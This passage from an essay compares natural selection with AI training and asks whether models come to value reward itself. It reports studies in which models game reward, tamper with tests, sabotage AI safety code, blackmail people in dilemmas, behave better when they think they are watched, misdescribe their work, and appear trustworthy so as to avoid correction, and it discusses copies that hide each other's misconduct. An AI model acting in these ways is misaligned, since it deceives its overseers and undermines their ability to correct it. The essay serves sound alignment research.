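The late version's honesty had come to depend on what it expected the grader to reward. When its documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so it had not simply become less honest. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave similar results.

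This is the strongest evidence so far that training can make a model aim at its reward, but it has important limits. One is that safety training may weaken the tendency. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the longer a model trained, the more it followed hints about reward over direct instructions. A commenter noticed that the released o3 did this less than the versions saved during training, and suggested safety training as the reason.

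The experiment also does not show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. A model might seek reward to avoid modification or gain influence later, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count this as reward-seeking too. Explicit valuing is narrower because it requires holding the criterion as a goal in itself rather than as a means. To show that a model explicitly valued reward, researchers would need a situation in which reward served no other purpose.

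*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. OpenAI may have used far more reinforcement learning on o3, which could explain the difference, but so could the tasks or how thoroughly the copies absorbed the documents.

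Results from late 2026 suggest that some newer models respond more to signs that someone is watching. In a quick test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 may have been trying to score well on the benchmark. But a model that aimed only to follow instructions might respond in the same way, because the added sentence also implies that the tester cares about conduct.

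Fable 5.2 also cheated least across peralice's whole benchmark, at about 10 per cent compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model, although it sometimes misdescribed its own solutions. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are much less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating is good for users, but it doesn't show that the models care less about reward, because a reward-seeker would also stop cheating if developers stopped rewarding cheating.

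### What makes reward-seeking more likely

Training a model on text about reward hacking can change its behaviour even before reinforcement learning. In early 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described Claude as either a frequent reward hacker or a model that never hacks rewards. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Models trained on the documents about a reward-hacking Claude became somewhat more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and they occasionally tampered with tests. The usual further training removed the most serious misconduct, but these models sometimes still reasoned more about maximizing reward.

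Learning to cheat can also lead to other misconduct. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about some ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious requests and reason about harmful goals. When they asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked on tasks by itself.

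When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the models' other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent, although they still cheated almost every time they could. One explanation is that rewarding cheating strengthens a general willingness to do forbidden things only if the cheating is forbidden. Højmark and colleagues caution that models trained this way can still generalize badly.

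Training on cheating seems to increase reward-seeking in particular. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that other researchers had trained to reward hack. On a harmless choice between two ways of writing a list, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Learning to cheat made both models more responsive to a preference unrelated to cheating, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

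A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* (2026) suggests that the variety of training tasks matters too. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it does not:

expected score = p × g + (1 − p) × h

Here p is the chance that the model reasons about reward, g is its expected score when it does, and h is its expected score when it does not. Suppose p is 1 per cent, g is 0.6 and h is 0.4. Training can raise the average score by increasing p, or by increasing h as the model learns skills for the task. If h reaches 0.6 while p is still small, reasoning about reward no longer raises the score and may never become common.

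With a thousand tasks, skills for one may not help much with the others, but working out what the grader rewards could help with nearly all of them. Every task then adds to p, while h has to improve separately for each. In simulations, reward-seeking was more likely to take over when the tasks were more varied, and it needed more variety to do so when it was rarer at the start. The result assumes that reasoning about reward helps from the beginning and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. Nobody has yet checked these assumptions by measuring g, h and p in a large model.

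Models will probably get better at working out what graders want, which would increase g. Similarly, the simulated birds that could plan far enough ahead did best when they wanted only worms. But a model's habits before reinforcement learning also matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how habits that are common at the start can become more common, because training can reinforce only what a model does.

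### Motives that earn the same score

Reward in training depends on what a model does, and very different motives can lead to the same actions. This idea is central to the behavioural selection model of Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research. In Mallen's account, a trained model contains many patterns of thought, some of which act like motives. A motive gains influence if the behaviour it produces earns reward, and loses influence if that behaviour does not. Training therefore cannot directly select between two motives that always earn equal scores.

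Suppose developers train a coding model on 1,000 problems and give it one point for each program that passes the tests. In 950 problems, the tests check what the user asked for. In the other 50, the tests contain a mistake, so a program that does what the user asked will fail. Suppose also that the model can solve every problem and notice every mistake. The last column of the table covers a case in which the developers truthfully offer the model full marks for doing nothing and say that they will study its choice.

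| What the model wants | Points from sound tests | Points from faulty tests | Total | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To do what the user asked | 950 | 0 | 950 | Does the task |
| To pass the tests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | Writes a program that passes |
| To get the most reward | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | Takes the full marks |
| To influence what the AI does after release | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | Does the task, to look trustworthy |
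| To achieve a distant goal that requires such influence | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | Does the task, to look trustworthy |

The faulty tests push the model away from the motive its developers intended. If the developers correct the tests, all five motives earn 1,000 points, so any of them can survive, including the intended one. The motive the model ends up with then depends on things other than the score, such as which motives it had before reinforcement learning and which are simplest to learn. A mixture could score just as well, for example wanting to pass tests when coding and to please the reader when writing.

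Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies this reasoning to reward-seeking. A motive's fitness here is how far the behaviour it produces leads training to keep that motive. Fitness-seekers are models that aim for influence over the AI's behaviour after release, or for a close cause of it, such as reward. Redwood Research argues that reward is not an especially likely target, because other such targets are just as simple and work in just as many tasks.

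Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers somewhat more plausible than the model with a distant goal in the last row of the table. That model needs extra reasoning to conclude that getting reward serves its real aim, and that it should stop seeking reward when something else would serve the aim better. Training never uses the second conclusion, so it may fade. However, Redwood Research thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to develop at all, and expects real models to have messier motives than these.

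A model could even care only about the reward that its current action affects. Researchers call this amount the return:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards that follow the action, and γ is a number up to 1, with values below 1 giving later rewards less weight. If the only reward is one point at the end and γ is 1, every action has a return of one point, and a model that aims at return behaves the same as one that aims at reward for the whole task. The two models could behave differently if developers rewarded some steps separately. This matters for safety because a model that chose each action only to increase that action's own return would be less able to carry out a long harmful plan.

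The offer in the table is a version of what Redwood Research calls an "honest test", in which developers give a model real control over its reward in an isolated system. A pure reward-seeker should accept unless it doubts the offer, even if it expects the developers to cancel its release as a result. A model that wants influence after release and a model that wants to help users should both refuse, so refusing does not show that a model has the intended motive. If developers keep retraining every model that accepts, they could end up with one that only looks trustworthy.

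These differences also affect how developers could use a model they do not fully trust. If they rewarded a reward-seeker for monitoring another copy of itself for misconduct, it would probably report what it found, because it would gain nothing from protecting the copy. A model that wanted influence might keep quiet, since a report could lead developers to withdraw both it and the copy.

### Teaching a model other values

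Developers don't have to rely on reward to produce the values they want. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how its Claude models should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on the constitution's principles changes how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its assigned goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 acted wrongly in this way in 22 per cent of the trials in one set.

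Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This reduced misconduct only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this training it fell to about 1 per cent. They then tried conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI system gave thoughtful advice. These were much less like the test but worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

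The advice also improved behaviour in a separate, wider set of checks, unlike training on dilemmas that resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of that narrower training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later Claude models in situations very different from its training. The blackmail test alone would therefore have been misleading.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AI systems that behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and similar improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. They think Claude was partly treating the dilemmas as the start of a dramatic story and acting as AI characters in fiction often do. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

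These results show that developers can change a model's behavior well beyond the examples they train it on. It is less clear whether the model now holds the values it learned. Anthropic published these dilemmas after the models' initial training ended, so the models could not have read about them, but they might still have recognized an obvious test of ethics. Højmark and colleagues' method could help researchers find out whether a model holds these values. They could give two copies of a Claude model opposite beliefs about whether their grader rewards ethical conduct, then check whether both still refuse to blackmail anyone.

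## What the human cases imply for trained AI

Natural selection has only one criterion, so a man who sincerely tried to spread his genes would want exactly what selection favours. In AI training, the criterion could be either the reward the grader computes or what the developers meant that reward to measure. A model could value the computed reward as fully as any mass sperm donor could value fitness, and still not want what its developers wanted.

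What scores well in training differs from what helps users whenever the grader makes a mistake, such as when a coding test is faulty. So even if most humans had turned out to value fitness, developers would still have reason to worry, because a model that valued its training criterion as much might care about its score and not about its users.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, adds a designer's intentions to the human case in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He imagines a demigod called Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to spread their genes. She gave them hunger, pain and a taste for sugar, tested groups of them in Africa as it was then, and came back in 2025. If people one day replaced their DNA with a synthetic molecule that resisted cancer, her reaction would depend on whether she cared about DNA itself or about any molecule that did the same job. She would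 have built the same humans either way. Developers can answer such questions about their own intentions, but the answers affect a model only if they influence its training.

### Concept, feedback, teaching and reward

The human cases and the simulations of simple agents suggest four things that help a mind adopt its criterion as a goal: having a concept of it, quick feedback, explicit teaching, and a reward for holding the goal. Training supplies all four to some extent, but the four don't all favour the same criterion.

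Language models learn during their initial training what rewards and graders are and, at least roughly, what developers want from an AI system. Learning about natural selection seems to have almost no effect on how many children people want, but the same may not hold for models. People learn the theory after selection has already given them other desires, whereas a model has these concepts before reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about the reward, or about the developers' wishes, whenever they help the model score well. Having the concepts does not make a model more likely to value one than the other.

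Quick feedback favours the computed reward, since a model often gets its score within minutes, whereas people wait decades to learn how many grandchildren they will have. The model gets much less feedback on whether it did what the developers intended, because someone has to check whether it deserved its score. If a model makes ten million attempts in training and people carefully read 2,000 of them, they check one attempt in 5,000. Training can't directly test some of what developers want, such as whether the model will behave well once nobody can correct it.

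Explicit teaching mostly favours the developers' intentions. Amish parents and preachers teach that large families are good, and Anthropic similarly trains Claude on documents about how it should act and why. Developers don't normally teach models to want a high score for its own sake, though models can learn this to some extent from text about reward hacking. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) expect teaching to work well. They point out that a person who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably consider it immoral too.

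The religious communities suggest that teaching has limits. Some children leave even the strictest of them, and Hutterite families shrank although the scripture stayed the same. Teaching predicts people's behaviour better when their neighbours reward that behaviour than when they don't. Training may likewise be a weaker predictor of what a model does in jobs where nobody grades its work.

Rewarding a model for holding the goal is harder, because graders score what it does and not why it does it. Similarly, an Amish mother gains prestige for having a child whatever her reasons. A perfect grader would therefore give the same score to a model that pursues the computed reward and one that pursues what its developers intended, but any grading mistake that a model can detect favours pursuing the computed reward.

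| Predictor | Does training supply it? | Criterion it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Having the concept | Yes, for both criteria | Neither |
| Quick feedback | Yes for the reward, but much less for the developers' intentions | Computed reward |
| Explicit teaching | Yes, if developers choose to | Mostly the developers' intentions |
| Reward for holding the goal | Only through the actions the goal produces | Computed reward if the grader makes mistakes, otherwise neither |

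By this comparison, a model is considerably more likely to adopt a criterion of its training than a person is to adopt fitness, but that criterion may well be the computed reward. It is unclear how much teaching can counteract this, since no human community has faced anything like millions of graded attempts. In the human cases, the best-supported predictor is a culture that both teaches people to have large families and rewards them for it. Developers' teaching should therefore work best when graders reward the same conduct, and weaken when graders reward something else.

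### Natural selection could not choose people's values

All of this assumes that natural selection and AI training are similar enough to compare. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks they are not. In the comments on Soares's essay, he argued that selection acted on people's values only indirectly. It changed genes, which shaped how the brain learns and what its inborn rewards are, and each person's values then formed within one lifetime. He said that expecting this process to produce people who value fitness is like trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

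Gradient descent acts on the finished mind much more directly than natural selection does. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, which fit in 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much, and gradient descent can change all of them at every step. Barnett and colleagues compare natural selection to adjusting a program that trains a neural network, rather than training the network itself. Such indirect control could easily leave the network with unexpected habits.

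James Payor replied to Pope that gradient descent is as blind as evolution to what is going on inside. It makes whatever small changes improve the score, rather than finding and adjusting a separate part of the model that holds its values. He expected the result to be a mess that later training would not tidy up. He offered as possible evidence that a language model trained only to continue text is hard to retrain to fill a gap in the middle of a passage, although a model that practises this from the start learns it easily. Pope answered that his objection did not depend on how tidy or efficient gradient descent is. It depended on evolution having a second learning process between itself and people's values, which gradient descent does not have.

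Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent acts more directly, but they don't find this reassuring. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that the small size of the genome may be one reason people are sometimes honest. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but the genome was too small to encode a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make them good friends. Gradient descent can instill an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could produce a model that sounds like a friend without being one.

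Pope's objection explains why so few people value fitness, and it makes "evolution failed, so AI training will fail" a poor inference. But it doesn't show that training will succeed. Developers can change every parameter, which helps them get the behaviour they reward. To get the right motive as well, they would need to know which changes produce it, and Payor is correct that gradient descent doesn't provide that information.

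Pope also objects that selection could not favour brains that valued genetic fitness if no brain could represent it. Payor replied that our ancestors did have a sense of their descendants. Pope granted that they had related ideas, but said that people today are more likely to value those ideas than fitness itself. The noble houses and Chinese lineages support both points. People made great sacrifices for a family line, but they usually defined it by a name, a title or male descent, and hardly ever by shared genes. If models similarly come to value whatever concepts are available to them while they learn, it matters a great deal that they can form concepts of both the reward and the developers' intentions.

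*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution produces a general plan for a human being, while training produces one particular mind. No genome of reasonable size could ensure that everybody, in every environment, grew up wanting the same abstract goal. But some people do want abstract goals, so training might find a mind like theirs even though selection could not find a genome that gives everyone such a goal. The human exceptions give this some support, since Simon Watson, as far as anyone knows, did not need unusual genes to want as many children as possible.

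### Did selection have a target?

A different objection is that evolution never had a fixed criterion for people to adopt or ignore. Kaj Sotala (2023) argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that selection favours particular traits, and that these keep changing. When soot blackened parts of industrial England, dark moths became more common because they were harder for birds to see than light ones. Light moths became common again when the air got cleaner.

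Sotala illustrates the difference between a target and a measure with an imaginary moth breeder who prefers light moths. One gene has a light and a dark variant, and each moth has two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light variants, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark ones. The breeder keeps all 36 of the lightest moths, 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest. The light variant's share rises from 60 per cent to

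(2 × 36 + 36) / (2 × 80) = 67.5 per cent

If we calculate each variant's fitness from these numbers, the light one's is higher. But the breeder wanted light moths, not fit ones, and the fitness figure only measures how strongly the breeder's choices favoured light moths.

On this view, humans still want what selection favoured, including sex, children and the company of others. Sotala also disputes that contraception was the turning point, because people have always weighed children against other things. Many foraging peoples limited the size of their families by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide.

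Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, replied that the breeder picks a colour first, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In the wild, whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce becomes more common, so survival and reproduction are closer to being the target than any colour is. He added that the behaviour favoured by reinforcement learning can also change over time. A program that learns the board game Go by playing copies of itself may benefit from a tactic only until its opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that such a program is always rewarded for winning, whereas selection can favour a trait and later favour its opposite. For example, some bacteria benefit from producing a poison until all their rivals are immune, and then from stopping.

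Gao has the stronger argument. In both the moths and the bacteria, carriers of the favoured trait leave more offspring, whatever that trait is, just as winning stays constant while the tactics change. Likewise, when developers use many graders with different preferences, reward is common to all of them, which makes it a more natural target for a model than any one grader's taste.

Sotala then separated two versions of the evolution argument and accepted only the weak one. In the weak version, a goal can keep operating after circumstances change, even if it no longer has the effect that led selection or training to produce it, so developers can't assume that a model will keep doing what they intended. In the strong version, the human example gives us good reason to expect a model's behaviour to depart almost beyond recognition from its intended goal. He rejected this because most people still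 want children and put great effort into raising them.

### Are eight billion people a success?

Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* and counts humans as a triumph for natural selection. The human population is over 10,000 times what one would expect for a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out this way.

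One critic answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to population size. Suppose 500 of 1,000 animals carry a gene that gives them an advantage over the rest but leaves every animal with fewer surviving offspring. Carriers leave an average of 0.95 surviving offspring each and the others leave 0.85. The next generation has 475 carriers among 900 animals, so the gene's share rises from 50 to 53 per cent while the population shrinks by a tenth. Cannell replied that humans do well on any reasonable measure, so the exact definition doesn't matter.

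Byrnes doubts that Ev would be so pleased. She would find people taking hormonal contraception, playing video games indoors and eating ice cream, and most countries having too few births to replace their populations. He thinks technology, which is still advancing, tends to satisfy inborn drives more and more directly. People might eventually copy their minds onto computers and abandon genes altogether. Cannell considers it circular to count a future human extinction as evidence that humans are a failure. He is right that events that haven't happened are not evidence. But the current population of eight billion is not good evidence about the next century either, because those people were born over many decades, during which birth rates fell in most countries.

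Another problem is that AI systems might achieve Cannell's kind of success and still leave their developers very disappointed. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace similarly calls humans "weirdly aligned" with natural selection. One reader replied that this supports a prediction that AI will be very good at surviving, but not that it will do what people tried to train it to do. Humans thrived while pursuing their own aims, and this could not disappoint natural selection because it has no wishes, but developers want their AI systems to do particular things.

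### Dogs, children and direct evidence

Some critics think selective breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. A breeder, like a developer, chooses both the environment and the behaviour to reward, and most dogs are friendly to people as a result. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2022 that if people were carefully breeding humans for friendliness, it might keep working until those humans were far more capable than people today.

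Dog breeding is a better match for the control developers have, but dogs have never had the chance to reorganise the world. A far more intelligent dog might prefer an owner who played with it all day, and might be able to find or make one. Breeding also leaves the two criteria in place, because a breeder who selects puppies for looking friendly at a dog show relies on a grader that can make mistakes.

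Barnett and colleagues think learning within a human brain is a closer parallel, since it and gradient descent both act directly on the connections that produce behaviour. Alex Turner similarly argued, in reply to Soares, that people do end up with human values, so at least one kind of learning system can form them easily. Byrnes also prefers this comparison but draws a less hopeful conclusion. In his story, Ev's choice of inborn drives corresponds to a developer's choice of rewards. Her choices were sensible, but people still came to want things she could not have predicted.

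The most radical suggestion is to stop comparing AI with anything. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that nobody should estimate casualties in the Ukraine war from the average of past wars when reports from the war itself are available. Evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now study how trained models behave. Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize and so have an interest in the answer, note that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely catch it plotting against them.

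In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist defends comparing AI training to evolution because evolution is the only optimizer known to have produced a general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares discount chatbots' friendly behaviour as evidence of their values, since developers trained them until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. Their comparison would be fairer if the coworker had spent years in a job that depended on seeming generous. Poisoning would still be unlikely, but the cookies would not be much evidence of generosity.

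Experiments such as those on o3 and Claude should count for more than a model's everyday friendliness or any comparison with squirrels, dogs or dukes. They give each side some support, because the o3 results suggest that training can teach a model to aim at its reward, while the Claude results suggest that developers can teach it to aim at something better.

But direct evidence comes from models researchers can test now, in situations they can set up. Byrnes expects future systems to keep learning after release and invent options their developers never considered, so he thinks no test before release could give high confidence. He thinks supervision during use could make a much bigger difference. Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, but developers can keep supervising their systems.

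### What a rare exception can prove

A single clear exception would refute the claim that no agent ever adopts its optimizer's criterion as a goal. Watson and Mitsutoki Shigeta come closest. If their reported statements are accurate, they may have valued having descendants for its own sake. Nobody in these cases weighed relatives by how closely related they were, so none of the cases shows anyone valuing inclusive fitness. The claim is therefore doubtful if the criterion is having descendants, but it still stands if the criterion is inclusive fitness.

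The evolution argument depends only on the weaker claim that most people do not adopt reproductive success as a goal, and a few men with hundreds of children cannot refute that. Exceptions would threaten the argument only if they were common among people who had the right conditions for adopting the goal. Suppose one person in 100,000 adopts this goal, and all of them come from the one in 1,000 people who have the concept, quick feedback, explicit teaching and a reward for holding the goal. The rate within that group is then one in 100. Nobody has measured these rates, but the example shows why the overall rarity of exceptions is a poor guide to how often models would adopt their training criterion, because training may supply most of those conditions every time.

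Even a reliable estimate would not be enough for developers to know which goals to expect from a particular training run. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that the human case shows a process can select for a criterion and produce minds with other goals. A person who values reproductive success for its own sake shows that such a process can also sometimes produce a mind with the criterion as its goal, but developers would still not know which outcome their own training will have.

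### One model and a thousand copies

Rarity also means something different for models, because humans vary and copies of a model hardly do. People have different upbringings and, apart from identical twins, different genes, whereas a company trains one model and runs many copies of it. Suppose a newly formed mind has a 5 per cent chance of valuing reward above everything else. About one person in twenty would then do so, but for a model there would be a 5 per cent chance that nearly all its copies do.

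| | 1,000 minds that form independently | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that value reward above everything | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that none do | Almost zero | 95% |
| Chance that more than half do | Almost zero | 5% |

Among 1,000 independent minds, between 30 and 70 would nearly always have the unwanted goal, and the others could restrain them. Jonathan Meijer had hundreds of children, but a mother, a foundation and a court with different aims from his were able to stop him from donating to new parents. But if an AI model has the unwanted goal, so does every copy of it, including any that the company uses to check the others' work. Different instructions or information can still make copies behave differently, but would not give some of them better motives.

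Variation also lets natural selection recover from failures. Cannell argues that it doesn't matter if most individuals fail to reproduce, and that if people's other reasons for having children stopped working, the genes of those who consciously pursue descendants would spread. Shoshannah Tekofsky's forecast about contraception relies on the same process. Thomas Kwa pointed out in reply that a powerful AI might not go through further selection like this. Developers could train several different models and let them check one another, but models trained on similar text with similar methods may share faults.

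Uniformity has one large advantage for developers. A test of one copy is evidence about all of them, whereas interviewing one sperm donor reveals little about the next. A correction can also reach every copy at once. Developers benefit from this only if they find the fault while they can still replace the model.
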